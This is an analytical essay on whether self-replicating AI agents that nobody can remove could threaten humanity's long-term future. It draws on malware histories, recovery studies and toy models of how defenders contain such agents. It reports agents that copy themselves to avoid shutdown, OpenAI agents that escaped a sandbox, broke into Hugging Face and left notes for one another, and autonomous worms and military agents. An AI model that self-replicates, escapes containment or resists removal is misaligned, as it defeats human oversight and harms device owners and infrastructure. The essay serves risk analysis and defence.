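# When self-replicating AI agents that cannot be removed would threaten humanity's long-term future

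## What separates a permanent nuisance from an existential catastrophe

A self-replicating agent is an AI system that can set up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. AI companies and governments have watched for this ability for several years. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute tests for it as a precursor to AI systems evading human control, and that earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed it among the capabilities that call for safeguards. Much of the worry is about shutting such agents down. An operator can switch off a program in one data center, but according to the paper, once copies are spreading over many people's machines, "there is no single off switch".

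Suppose that such agents are running on a few million cheap internet-connected devices, mostly TV boxes and home routers whose owners never noticed the break-in. Criminals have built networks of roughly this size before. The Cybernews article *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million Android devices that Cybernews reported on in 2025. The agents copy themselves, run small scams to pay for what they need, and use up bandwidth and electricity. Security firms clean thousands of devices a day, but the agents take over thousands more, and nobody can get rid of them. People still go to work, laboratories keep publishing, and the economy grows, if a little more slowly than it would have. Something more would have to happen before humanity lost its long-term future.

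*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, suggests that small models may be months away from replicating this way, though today's small models still make mistakes when they have to carry out all the steps in sequence. Cybernews quotes the Anthropic team's advice to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay". In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagines the future internet as an ecology in which some agents live off infrastructure beyond human control, and he suggests that people may need to release their own agents to act as white blood cells. Humanity could live with uncontrolled agents for decades under that arrangement, but it could also be destroyed by another threat that the agents had made worse.

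### Two kinds of replicator

What an agent has to copy depends on where its model runs. The model is a set of weights, the billions of numbers learned during training. Ordinary software around the model gives it instructions, stores its notes and lets it run commands on a computer.

A weight-based replicator carries its own model or downloads a new copy, and runs it on the machines it occupies. Evaluators often consider only this kind. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. An API-based replicator copies only its instructions and memory files. It uses a model that someone else hosts, which it calls over the internet through an application programming interface (API).

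A self-replicating agent that calls its model through an API has far less data to copy than one that carries its own model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an early 2026 essay on the API-based kind, uses the example of OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for building agents. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters total about a terabyte, twenty million times as much. On a home connection that uploads ten megabits a second, the files take a fraction of a second and the weights more than nine days. Smaller models narrow the gap, but a model with nine billion parameters at the same precision is still 18 gigabytes and takes about four hours to upload. The essay credits the idea of API-based replication to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in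 April 2025 and that already included an "API only" case.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a system that survives by moving only its keys, policies and memory to a new server and resuming work there. It treats every machine as disposable and continues as a "lineage" although no single instance lasts. Because it copies so little, it depends on others to supply a model. A replicator that uses a model through an API stops when no host will serve it one, whereas a replicator that carries its own model weights needs only hardware good enough to run them. Open-weight models reduce the dependence on any particular host, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

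*Personality Self-Replicators* treats API-based replicators as the lesser danger. It argues that, on current designs, a model able to copy its own weights would have to be so advanced that takeover became a real risk. Zhou and Freeman's experiments weaken that link. If models small enough to run on a handful of TV boxes can soon replicate, there may be weight-based replicators that don't need any company's servers but are still far too weak to plan a takeover. Such agents would be hard to remove but would have no plans against anyone, and it is not obvious how much we should fear them.

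### Agents without strategic intent

Strategic intent means a lasting plan to gain power over people or to stop them from regaining control. Continuing to run, copying itself and earning money are local aims, even when an agent pursues them persistently. An agent that moves to a new server because the old one is about to shut down, or hides from a virus scanner, has a local aim. An agent that sabotages a national cyber-defense agency because it foresees that the agency will one day find a way to remove every copy has strategic intent. Some cases will be borderline, because an agent that is persistent enough about continuing to run can look from outside as if it is resisting human control. The distinction depends on whether the plan extends beyond keeping the copy running to affecting what people in general will be able to do.

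In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) draw a related distinction between two kinds of systems that pursue the wrong goals. Some game their specifications, satisfying the letter of an objective in a way that nobody wanted, while others scheme and seek power in pursuit of long-term strategic goals. An agent does not need such long-term goals to replicate. For example, one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* places agents in a simulated environment where an automated process periodically shuts services down to reclaim resources. An agent could copy itself in response to that threat without having any view about humanity.

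Intent here means the agent's own intent, regardless of who released it. Palisade's researchers distinguish worms that people deploy deliberately from replication that an agent starts on its own. A criminal with large ambitions can release agents that don't share them, and an agent can escape its operators merely to finish a task.

A population of agents without strategic intent would still keep running, copy itself and take resources. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists the resulting harms as cryptocurrency scams, phishing, lost computing power and bandwidth, and bulk spam and manipulative content. It compares the agents to computer viruses, which lose people a good deal of money, time and trust without putting civilization at risk, and considers an existential threat unlikely. A 2025 study described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*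 puts far more weight on autonomy, persistence, objectives, and access to tools or networks than on the ability to copy alone. Agents that nobody can remove are persistent by definition. If they also lack the objectives that people most fear, the danger has to come from what they can access and from what else is happening in the world at the time.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, is that an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in a desirable way. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents this alongside a shorter definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, that an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's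 long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes this as "getting locked into a bad set of futures" and names three forms it may take: humanity goes extinct, civilization collapses and never recovers, or civilization survives in a terrible and permanent form that has little or no value.

Enormous suffering can fall short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the two world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely show on a graph of world population. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's people but allows for eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. They class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as catastrophic. In the reference entry *existential catastrophe*, the fall of civilization likewise counts only if it is both global and irreversible.

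Bostrom explains why recovery matters so much with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest gap between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only extinction would deprive humanity of all that time.

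Ord's permanently bad state is the hardest form to apply to agents that merely get in the way. Bostrom describes two kinds of case that come close. In "plateauing", progress flattens out far below technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In the other kind, technology matures but competition then erodes what was achieved. His examples include undesirable evolutionary competition in a large ecology of machine intelligences, and replicators that burn up cosmic resources in a race to colonize space. A mere slowdown is different, because an economy that grows by 1 percent a year instead of 2 takes about twice as long to reach any given size but still reaches it. Bostrom counts even a delay of several million years as brief, provided that humanity ends up on course to put most of its attainable resources to good use.

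A small loss that never ended would be harder to classify. Suppose the agents consumed a fixed 1 percent of the value of humanity's future for ever. Bostrom's most modest estimate of what lies ahead, a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, comes to 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. The loss would then be equivalent to 10<sup>14</sup> lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. A loss that large is hard to call a nuisance, but 99 percent of the potential would survive, so it would not be drastic in Bostrom's sense. His term "flawed realisation" refers to a future that attains only a small part of the value it could have had. For their presence alone to meet that definition, the agents would have to take most of the future's value permanently. It is also hard to believe that defenders with a billion years to work on the problem would never reduce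 the agents' share.

The exact definition matters here because a 1 percent chance of extinction lowers expected value by 0.01*V*, the same amount as the endless tax. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves explains that a definition can measure lost potential or a fall in expected value, and can judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. If expected value is the measure, the day the agents became impossible to remove might itself be an existential catastrophe, provided that it lowered humanity's prospects far enough, even though nothing had yet gone wrong. Under an outcome-based definition, the catastrophe is the extinction or collapse that may come later, and the agents are at most among its causes. The outcome-based definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, is more useful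 here because it separates the agents from the disaster and lets us ask how they would bring it about.

### Permanent agents and permanent losses

Smallpox was endemic for thousands of years. People's efforts held it down but did not eliminate it, and it killed on a scale that no computer virus approaches. Yet over the same millennia the human population grew and people built cities and universities. They eventually learned enough to vaccinate against the disease and, by 1980, to eradicate it. A large asteroid impact, by contrast, would be over in moments but could end humanity. How long a cause lasts tells us little about how long the loss lasts. Even proof that self-replicating agents will be endemic would therefore leave open whether they threaten humanity's long-term future.

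Permanence and existential catastrophe sometimes coincide. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks. The regime's persistence is itself the loss, because the regime controls the decisions on which everything else depends. Agents without strategic intent may control a great many devices, but people still decide what to build, whom to elect and how much to spend on fighting the agents.

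So an explanation is needed of how agents that nobody can remove would cause an irreparable loss. Bostrom sets a similar requirement for scenarios of permanent collapse. One would expect survivors to rebuild eventually, so a plausible scenario needs "an account of why recovery would not occur". He was not discussing AI agents on hijacked devices, but the requirement applies equally to them. Their permanence explains why the nuisance continues, but not why humanity would fail to prosper alongside it.

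A permanent nuisance might become an existential catastrophe in three ways. After a war or a pandemic had brought civilization down, the agents might occupy or disrupt the surviving computers and keep people from rebuilding. They might add to other dangers by making it easier for people to misuse AI, or for a later misaligned system (a more capable AI with strategic intent that appears when the agents are already widespread) to take control. Or the population might grow more capable, through better models and selection among the copies, until civilization could no longer cope with it.

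## The view that persistent agents stay a nuisance

One can doubt all three routes at once. Computer viruses have copied themselves between machines for decades, hardly anyone expects to be rid of them, and they have never come close to threatening civilization. Self-replicating agents may simply be more of the same. People who think so usually offer the comparison and leave the reasoning implicit, so the premises below are a reconstruction:

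1. Societies already live with self-copying software that they cannot eradicate.
2. The damage from such software stays bounded, because defenders do more to fight it as the damage grows.
3. Agents without strategic intent do not coordinate to defeat the defenders' response.
4. Humanity can recover from losses that stay bounded in this way.
5. Therefore, agents without strategic intent will cause only recoverable losses, even if nobody ever removes them all.

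Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Botnets, networks of hijacked devices under a criminal's control, have existed since the early days of the internet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and the best evidence for it comes from the history of earlier malware.

### Three pieces of malware and what was left of them

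On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spread across the small academic internet through software flaws and weak passwords. It infected the same machines repeatedly, and many slowed to a halt. The usual estimate, which began as a rough guess, is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Programmers at several universities circulated fixes within about a day, and administrators had cleaned most of the infected machines within the week. The US General Accounting Office estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and he received probation, community service and a fine. The worm died out, but the Pentagon's research agency responded by funding the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to organize the defense against future attacks.

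Conficker was much harder to remove. It appeared in November 2008 and spread mainly through a flaw in Windows, on machines whose owners had not installed the patch Microsoft had released a month earlier. By mid-January 2009 the security company F-Secure estimated that it was on almost nine million computers. Infected machines looked for instructions at web addresses that changed every day, so a coalition of companies and internet registries, the Conficker Working Group, began registering the addresses before the worm's operators could. The operators raised the number of possible addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, and the group recruited more registries to keep up. The operators still got some instructions through by another channel, which they used in April 2009 to install spam software and fake antivirus programs. After that they did very little with the network, and eventually they abandoned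 it.

Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines still carried Conficker six years after the defenders took over its addresses. National cleanup campaigns had made no visible difference, and the worm was disappearing even more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP. The Cyber Secure Institute suggested in 2009 that the worm's cost might be as high as $9.1 billion. That figure is very crude, but even if it is right, it is only about 0.015 percent of the world's output that year.

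Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking details. Its operators later rented out access to infected machines, often to gangs that installed ransomware. It spread largely by email and usually needed somebody to open an attachment. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, with damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ukrainian police put the losses at $2.5 billion. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests. They then used the servers to send infected machines an update that deleted the malware in April. This was an unusually thorough removal for a botnet of that size, but *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that Emotet was spreading again within a year. It returned in November 2021 with the help of another botnet, and by March 2022 Black Lotus Labs had counted about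 130,000 infected machines, roughly 8 percent of the earlier total.

### Why defenders might keep the damage bounded

Each time, the response roughly matched the size of the problem. A few programmers dealt with the Morris worm, much of the industry that runs the internet's address system responded to Conficker, and police from eight countries acted against Emotet. The response also faded once the remaining damage was tolerable. Few people would pay to track down the last million machines infected with Conficker when they were doing so little harm. Malware can therefore persist partly because defenders choose not to remove it, which makes its persistence a poor guide to what they could do if they had to.

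A toy model shows how this could hold a population of agents in place. Suppose that the agents would double every week if nobody fought them, which is growth of about 10 percent a day. Defenders shut down 2 percent of the running copies each day as a matter of routine, and each additional million copies alarms them into shutting down another 1 percent a day. The population stops growing once the removal rate reaches 10 percent, which happens at eight million copies. In general it settles at

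*N* = (*g* − *r*) / *k*

where *g* is the growth rate, *r* is the routine removal rate and *k* is the extra removal that each additional million copies provokes. If the agents get better at spreading and *g* rises to 20 percent, the population settles at 18 million instead of eight. The agents are endemic in both cases, and people pay a larger but fairly steady price for living with them.

The model's numbers are invented, but it shows that premise 2 requires defenders to be able to raise the removal rate to match the growth rate. If they could never shut down more than 9 percent of copies a day, whatever they spent, agents that grew by 10 percent a day would keep spreading until they ran out of devices. Defenders must also respond in time. If they take two weeks to react, a population that doubles weekly only quadruples, whereas one that doubles daily could grow 16,000-fold if there were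 enough devices to hold it. Ordinary malware may spread faster than these agents. NotPetya did much of its damage within hours in 2017, while in its report, Anthropic expects a replicator on cheap devices to be slow, "with a doubling time of days", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

Defenders also respond to damage they can see. An agent that only uses a little electricity on somebody's TV box will provoke almost no response. That is fine as long as the agent does nothing worse, but by the time it does, there may be a great many copies.

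### The skeptics

*Personality Self-Replicators* comes closest to holding the whole view, at least for API-based replicators. Its author put the chance of serious harm during 2026 below 20 percent, excluding scams that people start themselves. One reason was that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, so the few companies hosting better models could cut the agents off. The author expects the threat to grow as models improve and eventually to merge with the threat from rogue models in general. A more optimistic commenter on the essay argued that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with honest trade, so most self-replicating agents might be ones that people are happy to deal with. He also thought that clumsy early replicators could help by using up the easy money that a more capable successor would otherwise use to grow.

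The security experts who spoke to journalists mostly made a narrower point. After Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's experiments in October 2026, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the work as an "interesting technical paper with a more than hint of vendor exaggeration". He also said that running a small model on cheap TVs is not a security crisis, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, objected that the capable model in the replication test ran on separate servers and that the simulated network had deliberately open ports. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), an opinion piece that includes his post, goes further than he does by dismissing the report as fearmongering.

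Palisade's study met a similar reception. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told the Guardian that its test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", and that the results might look far less scary on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He also said, according to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that sending 100 gigabytes across such a network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that self-replication was probably less urgent for now than ransomware and stolen credentials. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

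These are good reasons to think that the agents are not here yet, but they are much less informative about what would happen once the agents were established. If small models improve as Anthropic expects, Shwartz Ziv's objection will no longer hold, and neither will much of Martin's. O'Reilly's point about noise should hold for longer, but it applies to large models on monitored networks. It barely applies to a small model spreading between TV boxes in people's homes, and it doesn't apply at all to an API-based replicator that travels as 50 kilobytes of text. Global News also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that nobody yet knows how likely the agents are to proliferate.

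Joshua Saxe, who led the development of Meta's AI security effort, seems more inclined to accept premise 2. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* quotes him as calling AI worms something to worry about "just like every other wave of cyber-attacks". But he also worries that his colleagues are not taking the risk seriously enough, and a response that grows with the damage depends on people taking it seriously.

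### An agent that works out its own attacks

Ordinary malware does not reason about a new target. Conficker relied on a few attack methods, and the main one stopped working on patched machines. Mirai, which took over several hundred thousand cameras and routers in 2016, spread to new kinds of device when people adapted it. An AI worm could make such adaptations itself. University of Toronto researchers have built one that looks for known weaknesses in each machine it encounters and devises an attack to exploit them. It used recently published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that were not in its models' training data, according to TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. Anthropic warns that a replicator "could also figure out unfamiliar devices on its own", as quoted in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating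 AI*.

This weakens premise 2, that defenders keep the losses bounded, because each piece of defensive work achieves less. A patch that would have stopped an ordinary worm everywhere now closes only one of many ways in. In the toy model, *k* falls, and if it halves, the population settles at 16 million copies instead of eight million. That would still be a nuisance, though a bigger one. The serious case is if agents adapt so quickly that the removal rate can no longer catch up with their growth.

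A defender of the view can reply that the Toronto worm finds only known weaknesses, and that the usual precautions also work against an attacker that can reason. Even a clever worm has less to exploit if a network has no default passwords and keeps its machines separated. Mike Wilkes, the security chief at Aikido Security, told TechTarget that "all the boring controls remain the path to mitigation". Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, added that AI threats don't make these controls obsolete, but do make it more damaging to carry them out poorly.

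Both men work for companies that sell security, so they have some interest in saying that security works. More importantly, they are talking about businesses with staff to apply the controls. The owner of a $55 TV box has no such staff and may never install an update. Smart devices receive patches less often than phones or laptops do, according to Formosa Deportiva. Conficker's last million machines belonged largely to people whom the cleanup campaigns never reached. The reply is therefore strong for banks and hospitals but much weaker for the devices where the agents could most easily persist.

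### An agent with nobody behind it

Police can arrest a person who writes malware, but an agent that has escaped its developers may have no one behind it to arrest. This difference weakens premise 2 less than it might seem to, because arrests did less in the three histories than one might expect. The Morris worm was gone long before its author stood trial, and Emotet came back despite the arrests in Ukraine.

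Losing the control channel is more serious. The Working Group neutralized Conficker by taking over the addresses it contacted for instructions, and police deleted Emotet through its own servers. Both methods worked because the infected machines took instructions from outside. A self-replicating agent can decide for itself what to do next, so a million abandoned agents would still be looking for money and new devices, whereas a million abandoned Conficker machines did very little. This also somewhat weakens premise 1, because some of the software that societies have learned to live with had already been cut off from its operators by defenders. Software that needs no operator could be a good deal harder to live with.

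Defenders of this view have a decent answer for API-based replicators, because the company that hosts the model is a central point of control. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that hosting services can shut down the agents' servers and payment companies can cut off their funds, although it leaves open how well cutting off funds would work against cryptocurrency. A weight-based replicator on stolen hardware avoids most of these controls. Defenders can still argue that having nobody in charge also limits the agents. Emotet returned because people wanted it back and rebuilt it. Agents with no one behind them would have no one to aim them at hospitals or plan a return after a setback.

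### Coordination without a plan

Premise 3, that agents without strategic intent do not coordinate against the response, already looks too strong. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digital Trends reports that they left notes for other agents as they went. Agents can help each other in this way without planning to gain power over people, because a note about how to get past an obstacle is useful for almost any limited goal.

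A defender of this view can weaken premise 3 to the claim that millions of agents without strategic intent will not keep up a joint campaign against everyone who tries to remove them. This is plausible. Such a campaign would go well beyond leaving notes during one break-in, and the agents that left those notes all came from one company and were attacking the same target. Separate lineages of agents on hijacked devices would often be after the same hardware, and they might fight over it as criminal botnets do. Mirai, for example, shut rival malware out of the devices it took.

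However, a lack of coordination may not be enough to keep the agents manageable, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without coordinating. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* makes this comparison and argues that about the worst thing defenders could do is reduce the agents' numbers without eliminating them, because the survivors would be the hardest to remove. A proportionate response does exactly this, since it eases off once the damage becomes tolerable. How far selection among the copies could go is a separate question, but defenders cannot assume that an uncoordinated population will stay as easy to control as it was at first.

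### The conditions behind the record

Premise 4 is that humanity can recover from losses that stay bounded. No recorded malware has come close to causing a loss from which humanity could not recover, and even if self-replicating agents cost a hundred times the highest estimate for Conficker, that would be about 1.5 percent of one year's world output. But the record covers less than forty years, and throughout that time defenders depended on companies to write patches, registries to redirect addresses, and police forces with working computers. If a war or a pandemic eliminated these institutions, the agents might still be running on surviving machines, and far fewer people would be left to respond.

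## The argument that persistent agents could block recovery from a disaster

A society that can rebuild can survive a great deal of destruction. Today people would rebuild largely with networked computers. Grid operators use them to restart power stations in the right order, water companies to run pumps, banks to make payments, and shipping firms to track what is in each container. Much of the knowledge survivors would need is also on computers. The University of Toronto researchers who built an AI worm said such worms put similar services at risk, as well as food, health care and government, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

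Suppose self-replicating agents were already endemic when a war, a pandemic or a long grid failure struck, though they had not caused it. People might have lived with them tolerably well until then. But copies would remain on the surviving machines and could take over repaired computers whenever people reconnected them. At best this would slow rebuilding, and at worst people would lose computers as fast as they restored them.

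Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. Researchers who study collapse have asked how survivors would recover, and security researchers have described agents that nobody could remove, but the claim that such agents could block recovery is mostly inference.

### Recovery without the agents

People who have studied collapse are mostly optimistic about recovery. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that civilization would have to collapse everywhere for the loss to be permanent, since any region that held on could help rebuild the rest. He thinks New Zealand, for example, would probably come through a nuclear war with most of its technology and institutions intact. This is partly why he puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at only about 1 in 1,000.

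The philosopher William MacAskill is similarly hopeful in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One of his examples is Hiroshima, where some districts had power again the day after the atomic bomb and trams were running on part of the network within three days. He worries more about fuel, because people today are burning the easily reached coal that survivors would want if they had to industrialize again.

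Luisa Rodriguez made more detailed estimates in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, which the Forethought Foundation funded. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power and telecommunications, produce little or nothing for more than six months. She thinks humanity would be exceedingly unlikely to go extinct within about a generation if half of all people died but roads and power lines survived. She thinks extinction would be very unlikely if 90 percent died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

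One of her reasons is that survivors could live for a year or more on what was left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm and fish. Another is that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom would already know how to feed themselves. She also expects survivors to live in scattered groups that would rarely die out together. If eight million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000.

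Rodriguez says that Lewis Dartnell, who helped supervise her work, and several academics in a Princeton group on systemic risk think civilization would fall more easily. In their view, it could well collapse after losing half its people or fewer, because the global economy has given up robustness for efficiency. *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past societies, opens with a chapter on this kind of fragility. Haydn Belfield's chapter in the same book, "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", discusses the connection between a collapse and humanity's long-term prospects.

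Self-replicating agents could do little to change Rodriguez's estimates, because survivors farming with hand tools would have no computers for the agents to infect. But she deliberately leaves out two other ways a collapse could end in extinction: a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation. If the agents matter, it is probably because they make one of these more likely.

Persistent agents might block recovery by giving distant regions the same problem. A nuclear winter would spare some places, but the same agents could be on machines in both New Zealand and Germany. Rodriguez's calculation about survival can be adapted to rebuilding, here with invented numbers. Suppose that 20 regions each have an independent 20 percent chance of restoring an industrial economy within a century. The chance that none of them does is then about 1 percent. If agents cut each region's chance to 5 percent,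 the chance that none recovers within a century rises to 36 percent. At the same rate, the chance that none recovers within five centuries is only 0.6 percent. Even agents that obstructed rebuilding this badly would have to do so for a very long time to make the loss permanent.

### How Maersk rebuilt after NotPetya

The shipping company Maersk's recovery from the NotPetya malware is one of the best-documented cases of rebuilding after a malware attack. NotPetya spread from Ukraine on June 27, 2017, through a tampered update to an accounting program. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack.

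Adam Banks, Maersk's former security chief, described the recovery at a conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). Maersk had about 16,500 servers and 65,000 user devices. When offices began dropping off the network, Banks ordered a complete shutdown, which took six to eight hours. Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. The company's internet phones were also down. Port staff switched to manual work to keep cargo moving, according to the newsletter article *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*.

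Microsoft could decrypt the computers only one at a time, which was too slow to be useful, so Banks decided to rebuild the whole Windows network from scratch. The backups had survived because the malware did not infect the storage systems, but the index of the backups' contents was on an infected server. Maersk had also lost all but one of its working copies of Active Directory, the Windows service that records who may log in and what they may use. The surviving copy was in Lagos, where a 48-hour power cut had taken the server offline before the malware could reach it. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent the company jet to collect him and the drive.

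Maersk's 2,000 technology staff then worked with 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM. They trained sales and support teams to set up computers from a new, clean copy of the software. They had planned to send this copy out on USB sticks but could not buy enough, so they used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to get it to local offices. The business took three months to come fully back online. The cost was $700 million, not counting lost revenue, according to Banks, who thought that the drive from Lagos had saved up to four weeks.

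The newsletter article differs on some details, giving Maersk's own estimate of $250 million to $300 million in losses and placing the surviving server in Ghana. But it also describes a recovery that depended heavily on one surviving copy, which Maersk had not deliberately kept offline.

### If the malware had kept adapting

NotPetya did not change during the rebuild, so once Maersk's staff had a clean copy of Windows that closed the holes it used, restored computers stayed clean. Agents that kept looking for new weaknesses could have retaken some of those computers as soon as staff reconnected them. Criminals already take over machines from each other's botnets. After US authorities charged a man with running a botnet in August 2025, other operators quickly took over as many as 95,000 of its machines, according to *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*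 (Jacobs, 2025). One rival botnet captured more than a quarter of them.

Suppose a repair team restores *s* computers a day and agents retake a fraction *f* of the clean ones each day. The number of clean computers then approaches *s*/*f*. A team restoring 1,000 a day would finish Maersk's 65,000 devices in 65 days if agents retook none. If agents retook 1 percent of the clean computers each day, the job would take about 105 days. At 2 percent, the team would never finish, because the number of clean computers would level off at 50,000. These rates are invented, but they show how a fairly small change in the agents' success could turn a delay into a permanent shortage. The team could avoid this by lowering *f*, either by fixing the weaknesses or by leaving most computers disconnected.

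Maersk also had a lot of outside help. Other companies lent it engineers, and the networks of Deloitte, IBM and Microsoft were working well enough to carry its software. After a global disaster, there might be no unaffected company to help. Old backups would also be less reliable. NotPetya did its damage within hours, so a backup from the week before was clean, but agents that had been endemic for ten years might be in every backup from that period.

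The comparison with NotPetya overstates the harm in one important respect, though. NotPetya was designed to destroy, whereas an agent that is trying to keep running gains nothing by wiping the computer it runs on. Rebuilders would mostly face machines that were slow or untrustworthy, rather than useless as Maersk's were. That is a smaller problem for someone who wants to look up how to repair a tractor, but it is almost as bad for a bank or a grid operator, who may not dare to connect a machine that someone else's software controls.

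### A botnet across the whole internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slower progress in AI capabilities after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack did little economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might seize the whole internet and hold it as a "persistent botnet". Such an attack would be much larger than the one on Maersk. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expected it to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

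The world produces more than $100 trillion in goods and services a year, so even $900 billion would be less than 1 percent of that. Amodei does not claim that such a botnet would stop civilization from recovering, but it would deprive rebuilders of the clean outside networks that helped Maersk.

Computer scientists raised two main objections. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News (*Could AI really take over the internet?*) that the internet joins many networks with different equipment and software, so there is "no single operating system to compromise". He added that its designers meant it to survive the loss of any part. John Thickstun of Cornell told Hürriyet Daily News (*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*) that the agents would need enormous computing power. Today's smart models need massive data centers, he said, and very little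 of the world's hardware could host them. He said he would find the fears more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could self-replicate on other systems.

Zhou and Freeman supplied some of that evidence the following month, though for much smaller models than the ones Thickstun meant. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Cybernews reports that the Anthropic researchers also got 15 cheap Android TV boxes to run a relatively large model together, though slowly. Thickstun's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt a fast takeover by the most capable models, but a much weaker reason to doubt that slow agents could persist on cheap devices.

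Misra's point about diversity is also weaker against agents that can figure out how an unfamiliar device works on their own. The internet is also less diverse than it looks, because many organizations depend on the same few suppliers. In July 2024, a faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Most were working again within about a week, but nothing was interfering with the repairs.

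Agents could obstruct rebuilding by holding enough of the machines that rebuilders need, without taking the whole internet. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that, for attacks in general, "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Hürriyet Daily News notes that hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software and build up defenses, so they would be among the more exposed.

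### Agents built to attack infrastructure

Governments might build agents to target those machines. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes AI agents that would plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. Dubber and Lazar argue that states could use such agents to coerce an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates even if an enemy has already destroyed the government that built it, which might appeal to small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

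If such an agent escaped, it could copy itself widely and divide its model among machines in different countries. Dubber and Lazar expect the resulting network to repair itself by replacing lost pieces, and think removing it entirely might require re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications. They concede that dividing a model this way makes it slow and that nobody has publicly shown a fully autonomous version. The weakest part at present is the final one, in which the agent must decide for itself how to carry out its mission. They answer doubts about reliability by pointing out that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt.

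Military agents would strengthen the recovery argument. They could be destructive without any strategic intent of their own, because a government would have chosen their targets. The timing would also be worse, because a dead hand would release them in the middle of a war, whereas the basic argument depends on a disaster happening to strike a world with endemic agents.

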